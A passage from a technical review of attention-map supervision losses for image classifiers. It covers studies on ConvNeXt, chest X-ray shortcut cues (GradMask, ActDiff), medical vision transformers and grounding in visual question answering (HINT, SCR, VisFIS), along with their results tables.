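ConvNeXt-T had the best Grad-CAM map of the four networks, at 0.877 with real images, and the attention loss left it unchanged. Its classification scores were the same to three decimal places with and without the loss. The channel mean varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of about 0.31 on real images) that its average is not very informative.

Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues suggest that the cause is the layer they supervised, which was the last convolutional layer in each network. In the other three networks, this layer is a 1 by 1 convolution, which combines all the feature maps at each location. In ConvNeXt, it is a 7 by 7 depthwise convolution, which filters each feature map separately. They conjecture that averaging these separate maps gives a nearly flat result with little spatial information, so the loss has little useful gradient. MobileNetV2,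 which did respond, fits this account because it uses depthwise convolutions elsewhere but ends in a 1 by 1 convolution. They did not measure the gradients, and they call the explanation plausible rather than verified.

The loss's rescaling step counts against it. This step makes every map run from 0 to 1, and dividing by the narrow range of a nearly flat map makes the gradient larger. The gradient would vanish if the channel mean were negative everywhere, because the ReLU would then set the whole map to zero.

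The design of ConvNeXt, introduced in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022), suggests another reason why the loss might leave classification unchanged. *Slimmable ConvNeXt* (2026) describes a block in which layer normalization directly follows the depthwise convolution. At each location, layer normalization subtracts the mean over all channels, which is exactly the quantity that the attention loss supervises before rescaling. If two channels have values of 3 and 1 at some location, adding 5 to both raises their mean from 2 to 7, but subtracting the mean gives 1 and −1 in either case. The supervised map therefore doesn't reach any later layer, and training could make it match the mask perfectly without changing any predictions.

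This is an inference from the architecture, and it does not explain why the map itself failed to improve. It does show that the choice of supervised layer can matter a lot, because the classifier may use an average taken after one operation and discard the same average taken after another.

Liang and colleagues found that a different loss can improve ConvNeXt's localization. They trained a map that weights the final features by the classifier's weights for the correct class, so each feature map counts according to its role in the decision. On bird photographs, this raised the localization score of the network's Grad-CAM map from 0.291 to 0.370, while accuracy barely changed (81.2% to 80.9%). When they trained a separate gate on the final features instead, the score fell to 0.253.

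Training the map at one layer can also improve maps at other layers. In B-cos networks, Rao and colleagues trained the map at intermediate layers and scored it at the input. Training at one intermediate layer gave similar gains to training at the input and ran 1.7 times as fast.

### Transfer to other maps

Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) also found partial transfer in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, using the handwritten digits with a gray patch in the corner. The table shows the percentage of the patch that each kind of map highlighted, so lower values are better. LIME, which neither loss used, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of an image.

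| Map scored | Ordinary training | Loss on input gradients | Loss on Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 |

Each loss worked best on its own map but also reduced the highlighting in the others. With random patches in the test images, the network trained on input gradients reached 98.8% accuracy, the same as a network that had never seen a patch, compared with 78.9% for ordinary training. This suggests that it no longer relied on the patch, although Friedrich and colleagues conclude from other explanation methods that the networks still do. LIME still highlighted a third of the patch in a network whose accuracy no longer suffered from it. Poor transfer can therefore come from faults in the second map as well as from overfitting to the first.

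Apparent transfer from the trained map to the measured one can also be an artifact. When Liang and colleagues trained their gate in Swin-T, a transformer, the localization score of its Grad-CAM map rose from 0.280 to 0.896. The loss did not use Grad-CAM, but the class score passed through the gate, and so did the gradients from which Grad-CAM computes its weights. When they blocked the gradient through the gate, without changing any prediction, the localization score fell to 0.256, so the apparent improvement had come from the gate's effect on those gradients.

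In ResNet-50, by contrast, almost all of the gain remained under this check (0.712 compared with 0.715). Much of it also remained when the classifier bypassed the gate (0.683, up from 0.584 with ordinary training), so the box loss had changed the features that the gate and classifier share. Boxes from the wrong images gave only 0.619. This is better evidence of transfer than the bottle study provides for the same architecture, because it separates a change in the features from a change in how the map is computed from them.

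### Why agreement between maps is not enough

If both the channel mean and Grad-CAM had moved onto the defects in every network, it would be less likely that the loss had fitted only a single readout. But both maps summarize the network's internal features, and as with CAMAL, the cells over a defect could still carry information from the background.

Adding more maps of the same kind does not solve this. Liang and colleagues scored their bird classifier with four methods, including one that uses no gradients, and found gains of 0.13 to 0.14 with all four. They point out that the methods all use the same box-supervised features, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

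A method that alters the image and measures how the output changes, such as RISE, is a more independent check. In *Where Not to Learn* (2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers with a loss based on searching for small image regions that support the prediction, then scored them with RISE and with gradient-based maps. Pointing accuracy improved in five of six comparisons. For ResNet-101, it rose from 40.3% to 46.0% with RISE and from 37.9% to 48.9% with Grad-CAM. Chen and colleagues caution that agreement between maps does not prove what a decision depends on.

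Liang and colleagues built a case where the maps did not show what the decision depended on. They combined pets with backgrounds so that the background predicted the species during training. In a network trained directly on its class-weighted map, 61.5% of the Grad-CAM attribution fell inside the annotated box, but accuracy was close to chance when only the animal was visible. Replacing the background changed about 74% of this network's predictions, and it changed the predictions of the network trained with a gate just as often.

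The bottle study has no comparable test, though its masks would allow one. Researchers could paint intact glass over each defect, or copy the defect onto an intact bottle, and check whether the classification changes.

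## Chest X-rays, where generalization and map quality come apart

The bottle study drew its training and test images from one benchmark, so any spurious cue in the training images was probably also in the test images. In a chest X-ray study first posted in 2019 and revised in 2021, Viviano and colleagues reversed the spurious cue between training and testing. They used masks to train networks to ignore distracting parts of the image. On real X-rays, the networks often generalized better even though their maps hadn't improved, and sometimes the maps improved without better generalization.

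### How the data tie disease to hospital or view

In the first task, networks had to recognize enlarged hearts in X-rays from two collections, PadChest from Spain and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The training set had equal numbers of enlarged and normal hearts and equal numbers of images from each collection, but 90% of the enlarged hearts came from PadChest and 90% of the normal ones from the NIH. The validation and test sets reversed these proportions. A classifier that recognized only which collection an image came from would correctly classify 90% of the training images but 10% of the test images.

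The second task was to recognize pneumonia in a single collection of X-rays with two views, in which the beam passes through the patient either from front to back or from back to front. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and in validation and testing 90% came from the other.

The mask for the heart task was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, because earlier classifiers trained on these collections had often relied on the patient's shoulder. The mask for the pneumonia task was one or more bounding boxes around the affected areas.

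### GradMask, ActDiff and the shuffled background

*GradMask* (2019) introduced a penalty on input gradients outside the mask, and four of its authors also worked on the X-ray study. For two classes with scores z₀ and z₁, the loss is

loss = cross-entropy + λ · ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∂|z₁ − z₀| / ∂x‖₂

The penalty is large if small changes outside the mask M would alter the difference between the two scores. In the original experiments, it reduced overfitting on small datasets. On some tasks, however, the network was too inaccurate without the penalty for it to help much, possibly because shrinking the images had eroded small tumors.

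Activation difference (ActDiff), which Viviano and colleagues proposed, uses masks without training a map. It makes a second copy of each image in which the pixels outside the mask are in random order, and penalizes any difference between the network's features for the two versions:

x′ = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ shuffle(x)

loss = cross-entropy + λ · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂

Here f(x) is the output of a layer near the end of the network, where features no longer correspond to positions in the image. If the two outputs are equal, the network cannot be using shapes in the background, but it could still use the background's average brightness, which shuffling preserves.

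As a control, they trained a network only on the shuffled copies, with no extra loss, and tested it on intact images. All the networks were ResNet-18s, and the results are averages over ten runs. They also tried Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty, which did not help on either X-ray task.

### A synthetic task where maps and accuracy improve together

Viviano and colleagues first tried the methods on artificial images, where the network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. In the training images, a small box appeared at the bottom right when there were two crosses and at the bottom left when there was one. The validation and test images reversed this rule.

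Classification performance is given as AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means that every positive image scores lower than every negative one. With ordinary training, the AUC was about 0, so the network had learned only the position of the box. With ActDiff, the network learned to distinguish one cross from two. GradMask also stopped the network from following the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance. Both methods moved the attention maps away from the box, and runs with a higher IoU generally had a higher AUC.

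The shuffled-background control was an exception even here. Its training images never contained an intact box, so it could not have learned which position went with which class. It classified the test images correctly, but its maps still highlighted the box.

### Enlarged hearts and pneumonia

The table gives results on X-rays with the reversed tie. For the IoU, each map keeps as many pixels as the mask contains. The occlusion map shows how much the output changes when each cell of a 15 by 15 grid is set to zero in turn.

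| Task | Training | AUC | IoU, input gradients | IoU, integrated gradients | IoU, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Enlarged heart | Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Enlarged heart | ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Enlarged heart | GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pneumonia | Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
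| Pneumonia | Shuffled background | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Pneumonia | ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Pneumonia | GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

For enlarged hearts, the shuffled-background control had the highest AUC, although its maps overlapped the mask no better than the ordinary network's on two of the three measures. ActDiff improved the maps far more but raised the AUC less. These differences in AUC are small relative to the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.09. None of the methods came close to the 0.93 that ordinary training reached when disease and hospital were unrelated.

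For pneumonia, the ordinary network's AUC of 0.20 means it usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones, as we would expect if it mainly recognized the view. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, but all three kinds of map moved further from the boxes. GradMask had the best input-gradient maps, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than chance. That is still well above 0.20, so GradMask probably reduced the network's reliance on the view.

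The IoU figures are hard to judge without the score of a random map, which Viviano and colleagues do not report. If a mask covers a fraction f of the image, a random ranking of the pixels has an expected IoU of about f / (2 − f). A circle that just touches the edges of a square image covers 79% of it, so a random map would score 0.65, more than any method reached, though the score would be lower for a smaller circle. For boxes that cover 10% of the image, the random score is 0.05, the same as the ordinary network's score with integrated gradients. ActDiff's fall from 0.05 to 0.02 may therefore be a fall from chance level to slightly below it.

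The mismatch between map quality and generalization is clearest for ActDiff and the shuffled background, neither of which trains a map. GradMask, the one attention loss that helped, raised both the AUC and the input-gradient IoU on both tasks. When disease and hospital were unrelated, it raised the IoU from 0.48 to 0.55 but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. The study is therefore stronger evidence against judging generalization from maps than against training with an attention loss.

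### Cues inside the mask and filters that respond outside it

Viviano and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a spurious cue can lie inside the mask. The camera view affects the whole chest, and when they averaged the training images of each class, the lungs differed as well as the shoulders and torso. The circular mask in the heart task leaves most of the chest visible, so any difference in contrast or sharpness between the hospitals remains visible too. No penalty on the background can remove such a cue. A network could have a perfect map and still recognize the hospital, much as a digit classifier can use a digit's color without using any pixels outside the digit.

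The other explanation is that a convolutional filter responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs in the image. If a network learns to detect the curved edge of the heart from pixels inside the mask, the same filter may respond to the curve of a shoulder. ResNet-18 averages its features over the whole image before classifying it, so the response at the shoulder affects the score and appears in the map.

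This would explain the shuffled-background control in the task with crosses. Filters that had learned to detect the edges of a cross could also respond to the edges of the box. The map would then correctly show that the box affects the output, even though the network had never learned to use the box's position as a clue to the class. Removal and insertion tests could not distinguish this edge response from learned use of the position either, because both change the model's confidence. Swapping the box's position could distinguish them, because it keeps the edges in the image and changes only the misleading information.

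### How much the results depend on the validation images

Viviano and colleagues used validation images with the same reversed tie as the test images to choose both λ and when to stop training. In a further experiment, they gave the validation set the same tie as the training set. They kept the other settings but fixed λ at 1, because they could not use these validation images to tell which value worked.

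| Test AUC with training-like validation images | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Shuffled background | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| ActDiff | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.37 |

GradMask and the shuffled background still helped on the heart task. On pneumonia, every method scored below chance, and ActDiff fell from 0.68 to 0.33. Its λ had changed only from 1.6 to 1, so most of its earlier gain probably came from using images with the reversed correlation to decide when to stop training. Viviano and colleagues sensibly recommend validating on data from a different environment, but a hospital with only its own images cannot do this.

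Another check makes ActDiff's success on pneumonia harder to interpret. When the researchers allowed much smaller values of λ, the search chose one of about 10⁻¹², and the AUC was 0.71. They suspect that ActDiff constrains the network strongly on this dataset even at tiny weights because the masks are small, but a penalty multiplied by a trillionth seems too small to matter. The learning rate may explain the result instead. It was nearly 600 times lower than in ordinary training, though the search for the ordinary network also covered similarly low rates and did not choose one. Batch normalization is another possible cause. If the shuffled copies pass through the network in training mode, they change the running averages that the network later uses for test images, even when λ is zero. Until someone separates these effects, the rise from 0.20 to 0.68 is weak evidence that matching the features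 made the network ignore the view.

Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their study used small samples, unusually strong shifts and only medical images. It also used a single architecture. They therefore do not conclude that map quality and generalization are unrelated in general.

### Transformers trained with medical annotations

Later studies have applied attention losses to transformers, often with larger gains in accuracy. In *Localization-Guided Supervision for Robust Medical Image Classification by Vision Transformers*, Ben Itzhak, Kiryati and colleagues trained networks to detect tumors in brain MRI slices and the liver in abdominal CT slices. Their attention loss raised the F1 score from 89.5% to 91.4% for tumors and from 79.1% to 88.8% for livers. A version of GradMask adapted to transformers reached 89.8% and 81.6%.

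The trained map combines an attention-weight map, which shows the last layer's attention weights from the classification token to the patches, and a patch-feature map, which averages the features in each patch's final output vector. In the liver task, training only the attention-weight map gave an F1 score of 82.8%, while training only the patch-feature map gave 87.5%. But the classifier reads only the classification token from the last layer's output, so the final patch vectors have no effect on the prediction. The patch-feature map could therefore match the liver perfectly without showing anything the decision used. The loss presumably helped by improving earlier layers, whose features feed both the map and the classification token.

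Ben Itzhak and colleagues take the close match between attention maps and tumors as a sign that the model based its predictions on the tumor. They support this with example images from the training set and report no removal test. The training and test slices also came from the same collections, so the higher scores do not show that the model would do better at a new hospital.

In chest X-rays, annotations have sometimes added little to accuracy. In *DWARF*, Luo, Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues (2024) reported that training attention maps with expert feedback significantly improved both diagnosis and interpretability. In *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this method as a baseline for classifying four conditions. They also tested a loss that needs no annotations and only makes the maps for different conditions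 less alike.

| Attention loss | Test AUC | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert annotations only | 88.4% | 66.9% |
| Different maps for different conditions only | 89.3% | 67.6% |
| Both | 89.3% | 69.4% |

Without either loss, the AUC was 88.1%. Expert annotations alone added 0.3 points, and adding them to the other loss left the AUC unchanged. The annotations may have contributed to the higher F1 score, but that score varied by one to two points between runs. Shu and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not test their faithfulness. Their robustness test added random noise to the images, which would not reveal reliance on a particular hospital or view.

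### Expert boxes and the word "faithfulness"

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained Grad-CAM maps to stay inside radiologists' boxes for seven chest conditions. They report better "spatial faithfulness", but all their measures of it capture only how well the map agrees with the boxes. As they increased the weight of the map loss, median accuracy stayed about the same, mean accuracy fell slightly, and results varied more.

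A follow-up, *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026), covers 14 abnormalities that can occur together. The network produces a separate Grad-CAM map for each abnormality in the image, and the loss compares each map only with that abnormality's boxes. The loss is the share of the map's stronger values that falls outside the boxes, similar to Rao and colleagues' energy loss. The table compares ordinary training with training at the largest loss weight tested.

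| Network | Share of map inside boxes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 |

The smallest weight, a tenth of the largest, produced most of the improvement in the maps. For EfficientNet-B1, it raised the share inside the boxes to 0.553. The maps changed a lot while classification changed little. We would expect this if the maps can move without much change in the decision, but it could also happen if the network switched to the right evidence and that evidence was no more useful on test images from the same collection. Faruqui and Dubey trained each network only once at each weight, so the differences in F1 may be due to chance. This time they state that the better overlap does not establish causal faithfulness. Akter and colleagues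 recommend that all such studies report overlap and reliance separately.

### Covering the finding and disabling attention

Hiding the diseased area is a more direct test. For *CheXthought* (2026), Sharma, Long and colleagues recorded 501 radiologists and trainees interpreting 50,312 chest X-rays aloud and using a cursor to trace the areas they were discussing. The researchers trained one vision-language model on the transcribed reasoning and another on the reasoning with the traced coordinates. They used the coordinates as training data, not as a target for an attention map.

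Adding the coordinates raised accuracy on two outside datasets from 52.3% to 62.7%, but the average correlation between the model's Grad-CAM maps and the radiologists' tracings fell from 0.083 to −0.004. When Sharma and colleagues covered the relevant area with black pixels, the model trained with coordinates still reported the finding in 4% of cases and the model trained without them in 6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The original model did so in 19.6% of cases, so most of the change came with the written reasoning. Sharma and colleagues did not cover unrelated areas of the same size, which would have shown whether the models were responding to the missing finding or to a black patch.

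Strong attention to a spurious cue can also have little effect on predictions. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined a transformer's attention heads, the sets of attention weights that a layer computes in parallel. In 62% of 200 chest X-rays, one head favored the corner where hospitals often print text. In one image, it put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch of text, about 68 times the share that patch would get if attention were spread evenly. Replacing the text with surrounding texture moved some of the head's attention to the lungs.

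Disabling this head in a fine-tuned X-ray classifier changed only 5.0% of the predictions, and images in which the head favored the corner were no more affected than the rest. Disabling two more heads changed 10.0%, again with no difference between the groups. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. The results are equally consistent with the classifier making little use of the text. In that case, an attention loss could move the head's attention to the lungs without changing the diagnoses.

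### Maps as a warning of errors at a new hospital

Viviano and colleagues compared whole networks, but a doctor needs to know whether a particular prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a map helps identify such errors. They trained a convolutional DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH images without an attention loss. They then evaluated both networks on other NIH images and on images from hospitals in California and Vietnam, with 303,768 decisions per network.

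A map's concentration on the chest can be measured by dividing the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the image the chest covers. Adding this measure for each decision to an error detector based on the network's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals.

For the convolutional network, the relationship between map concentration and errors even changed direction between hospitals. After accounting for confidence, NIH predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, while in Vietnam such predictions were more likely to be correct. An error detector fitted at the NIH therefore performed worse in Vietnam when it included the maps. In Vietnam, 56.6% of the network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps reduced this to 50.3%, while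 keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced it to 42.1%.

A map can stay inside the chest and still miss the disease, because the chest is much larger than a radiologist's box. On the radiologist-outlined California images, the highest point of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the finding in 57.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% for points chosen by radiologists. Chapagai and colleagues did not test whether training with boxes would make the maps more useful for identifying errors.

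## Visual question answering with human, irrelevant and random regions

Few of the studies described so far checked whether an attention loss still helps when its target regions are wrong. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) did so in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, using two losses designed for models that answer questions about photographs. They trained models with each loss on regions that people had found relevant, on irrelevant regions and on random ones. Accuracy rose by eight to nine points in every case.

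### The task and a test with changed answers

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a question such as "What color are the bananas?" The models in this debate choose the answer from a fixed list, whereas present-day vision-language models write it out. Many questions have a usual answer, so a model can often be right while barely using the image. In *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Wu and Mooney (2019) note that "tennis" is the answer to about 40% of questions beginning with "what sport". The spurious cue is therefore in the wording of the question, which an image mask can't cover, so an attention loss can only encourage the model to rely more on the image.

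*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced the VQA-CP ("changing priors") test to expose this habit. The test groups questions that share their first few words and their correct answer, and each group goes entirely into either the training set or the test set. In the first version, the most common answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing. In the second version, which the experiments below use, "no" is more common than "yes" in training and less common in testing.

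Most of the experiments use UpDn, a model from 2018. An object detector picks out regions of the image, typically 36, and describes each with a feature vector. UpDn uses the question to compute attention weights over the regions and adds up the weighted features. It then combines the sum with an encoding of the question and gives every candidate answer a score between 0 and 1. In Shrestha and colleagues' runs, UpDn scored 64.4% on VQA v2, where training and test answers have similar frequencies, but only 40.1% on VQA-CP.

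### HINT and SCR

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) proposed HINT, short for Human Importance-aware Network Tuning, in *Taking a HINT*. It uses maps from an earlier experiment in which people saw a blurred photograph and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. These maps cover about 6% of the data. Each region gets a human score

s = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

where E_in and E_out are the map's average values inside and outside the region. The model's own score for a region is the gradient of the correct answer's score, summed over the region's features.

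Because the two kinds of score have different scales, HINT compares only their order. For every pair of regions that the model ranks in the wrong order, the loss adds the difference between the model's two scores. Suppose three regions have human scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 and model scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The model wrongly ranks the first region below the other two, so the loss is (0.4 − 0.1) + (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.4. HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%.

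Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the ranking loss to UpDn's attention weights, and accuracy stayed at 39.4%. They argue that the later layers can ignore the image even when the weights are on the right regions. When they masked regions, the size of the change in the answer's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

Wu and Mooney's method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), addresses a different error. Asked what a man is eating, UpDn answers "hot dog", a common answer in training, although the region with the most influence on that answer shows a banana. SCR starts from a set of six candidate regions per question and has two losses:

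1. At least one candidate region should have as large a gradient for the correct answer as any region outside the set.
2. If wrong answers score higher than the correct one, their gradients for that candidate region should fall relative to the correct answer's. The loss covers up to five such answers.

SCR reached 49.2% with candidate regions from the human attention maps and 49.5% with candidates from people's written explanations. It reached 48.5% without extra annotation, using regions that matched nouns in the question and answer. On average, the noun-matched sets contained only 54% of the objects in the attention-map sets, so the similar accuracy was an early sign that the exact choice of region mattered little.

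### The same gain with the wrong regions

For the irrelevant regions, Shrestha and colleagues replaced each human score s with 1 − s, which reverses the ranking. For the random regions, they drew scores between 0 and 1, either just once or on every pass over the data. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Regions | HINT, test | HINT, training | SCR, test | SCR, training |
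|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2 | 73.9 | 49.1 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 71.2 | 49.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 72.0 | 49.1 | 70.0 |
| Random, redrawn each pass | 48.1 | 71.9 | 49.2 | 69.6 |

UpDn without either loss scored 40.1% in testing and 84.0% in training. Random scores redrawn on every pass helped as much as the human maps, even though they cannot teach a model where to look. None of the differences in test accuracy between versions of the same method was statistically significant.

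Shrestha and colleagues also compared individual answers. HINT trained with human regions and HINT trained with other regions were both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of the test questions, which they take as a sign that the versions work in much the same way. But the irrelevant and random versions matched one another more often, on 94% to 97% of questions, and even UpDn without HINT matched the human version on 84%. Human regions therefore seem to have changed which questions HINT answered correctly, though not how many.

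Shrestha and colleagues then removed the regions altogether. Their replacement adds a second cross-entropy term that pushes the score of every answer, including the correct one, toward zero:

loss = BCE(P, correct answer) + λ · BCE(P, 0)

Here P is the list of answer scores and BCE is binary cross-entropy. When this loss was applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, accuracy was 48.9% on VQA-CP and training accuracy was 78.0%, so the gain does not require the regions.

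It is less clear why the zero loss works. Suppose a model can use only the question, and the training answer is "no" 70% of the time and "yes" 30%. The best scores under ordinary training are 0.7 and 0.3. With λ at 1, the extra term halves them to 0.35 and 0.15, so "no" still scores higher. If training ran until the loss stopped falling, the model would give the same answers as before. The gain must therefore depend on how the scores change during brief fine-tuning. Shrestha and colleagues report the result after eight passes, but their experiments do not track these changes.

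### Where the extra correct answers came from

All the methods lowered training accuracy, which Shrestha and colleagues attribute to the model forgetting the usual answers. They add that a model that truly relied on the image should improve in both training and testing. This expectation is too strong, because the usual answers help in the training set, and a model that stopped relying on them could lose accuracy there even if it used the image well. The drop in training accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model used the image better, and the evidence against better use comes from the results with random regions.

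The breakdown by type of answer shows how forgetting could help. Test accuracy is again in percent.

| Training | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human regions | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 |
| HINT, fixed random regions | 66.9 | 13.8 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human regions | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| SCR, fixed random regions | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| Zero loss on 1% of the data | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 |

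Almost all of the gain came from yes/no questions, on which UpDn alone scored below chance. Because "no" is the usual answer in training and "yes" in testing, a model can gain many points by answering "no" less often. Accuracy barely improved on counting questions, which require finding several objects.

For SCR, human and random regions gave equal overall scores, but human regions gave 2.9 points more on "other" questions and 4.4 points less on yes/no questions. A weaker preference for "no" cannot help with "other" questions, so the human regions may have had some value there. Any such value was small, because the zero loss did almost as well without any regions.

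HINT shows a similar difference on VQA v2, where forgetting the usual answers does not help. Its accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with human regions and to 59.5% with fixed random ones. SCR's accuracy fell to about 61% with both.

### Better maps, but few grounded answers

The human regions did affect the maps. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region with the largest gradient was among the three that people had found most relevant. By this measure, 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's were properly grounded, more than when the methods were trained with irrelevant or random regions. With 36 regions, one picked at random would be among the top three about 8% of the time.

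The rank correlation between HINT's gradients and the human scores followed a similar pattern. It was 0.10 after training on human regions and about 0.05 after training on random ones, compared with 0.01 for UpDn alone. For SCR, however, irrelevant regions gave a higher correlation (0.06) than human ones (0.03).

HINT's map therefore came somewhat closer to the human regions, but its accuracy would have risen just as much without this change. Both measures also use the gradients that HINT and SCR train, so they show only how well the maps agree with the human regions.

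### VisFIS, where human regions do help

The most direct reply came from Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), who reported in *VisFIS* that human regions can improve accuracy when the training makes fuller use of them. Their method adds four losses to ordinary training:

- Sufficiency: the model should answer correctly when only the relevant objects remain.
- Uncertainty: it should spread its probability evenly over all answers when only irrelevant objects remain.
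- Alignment: its gradient map should match the human scores, as measured by cosine similarity.
- Invariance: its gradients on irrelevant objects should be close to zero.

The first two change the input and don't require an attention map. Ying and colleagues remove an object by replacing its feature vector with a vector of −1s.

They built tests with changed answers from three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes and exact masks, GQA has questions generated from detailed object labels, and VQA-HAT has the human attention maps that HINT uses. On VQA-HAT, they scored only the "other" questions. The table gives UpDn's accuracy in percent.

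| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random objects removed | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS, human regions | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random regions | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS was significantly better than both kinds of training without annotations on all three datasets. It also gained 0.8 to 3.0 points on tests with the same answer frequencies as the training data, so it did not simply trade accuracy on these tests for accuracy on tests with different answer frequencies.

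The poor result with random regions is weaker evidence than it looks. Random VisFIS trains the model to answer from the wrong objects and to be unsure when the right ones are visible, so we would expect it to hurt the model. The comparison with randomly removed objects is more informative, because that training regularizes the model similarly without misleading it.

The gain was much smaller in LXMERT, a transformer that was already far more accurate on CLEVR-XAI. VisFIS raised its accuracy on the changed test from 73.8% to 74.8%, and random regions lowered it to 71.8%.

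In an ablation on CLEVR-XAI, the alignment loss alone raised UpDn's accuracy from 36.8% to 41.6%, more than any other single loss, and raised the map's rank correlation with the human scores from 0.29 to 0.37. All four losses together gave the best accuracy, 43.8%, but a correlation of 0.23, lower than the 0.29 from ordinary training. The accuracy gain therefore did not require closer agreement with the human scores.

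Ying and colleagues propose that agreement matters only when the map is also faithful. They grouped four million predictions on CLEVR-XAI by faithfulness, measured by how the model's confidence changed when they kept or removed the objects the map ranked highest. Among the most faithful maps, predictions were correct about 90% of the time when agreement was highest and about 12.5% when it was lowest. Among unfaithful maps, agreement was almost unrelated to accuracy. They acknowledge that this pattern need not be causal. A question with one obvious, easily detected object could produce a faithful map, good agreement and a correct answer.

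Accuracy on the ordinary test had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the test with changed answers. Adding Ying and colleagues' measures of sufficiency, invariance and uncertainty did not improve predictions of accuracy on the changed test.

### Measuring grounding without a map

In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) test grounding without relying on gradients or attention weights. They run the model three times on each question: with all detected objects, with only the relevant ones and with only the irrelevant ones. An answer counts as grounded if it stays the same with the relevant objects alone and changes with the irrelevant ones alone. The second requirement rules out models that ignore the image, since their answers would never change.

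On GQA, 25.4% of UpDn's answers were grounded. HINT raised this to 26.0%, so it hardly changed what the answers depended on. VisFIS raised it to 32.6%, but this result is less certain because VisFIS, like GAIN, trains on images with parts removed, and the test also removes objects.

The test also casts doubt on gradient-based figures such as HINT's 29.76%. Reich and colleagues measured how well different maps of UpDn ranked the relevant objects first. The match for Grad-CAM differed little between questions with grounded answers (10.4%) and the rest (8.5%), while for attention weights it was 60.9% and 26.6%. They also cite Ying and colleagues' finding that attention weights were among the most faithful maps of UpDn on GQA, which conflicts with the low correlation in the HINT experiments. Which map to train may depend on the dataset and on how researchers compute the gradients.

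When the usual answers changed, accuracy fell less for grounded answers than for others. The ratios of correct to incorrect answers that Reich and colleagues report for UpDn imply a drop from about 57% to 44% for grounded answers and from about 53% to 30% for the others. Models trained with HINT and VisFIS showed the same gap. The questions with grounded answers may simply be easier, but the pattern fits the idea that a model needs the image most when the usual answer is wrong.

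### Relevant objects missing from the input

An attention loss cannot direct a model to an object that the detector has missed. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that the detected features contained all the relevant information for only 30% of their GQA training questions. The usual method of choosing target regions by their overlap with the annotated boxes added further errors. It marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, compared with 2.6 when the object's name and attributes also had to match.

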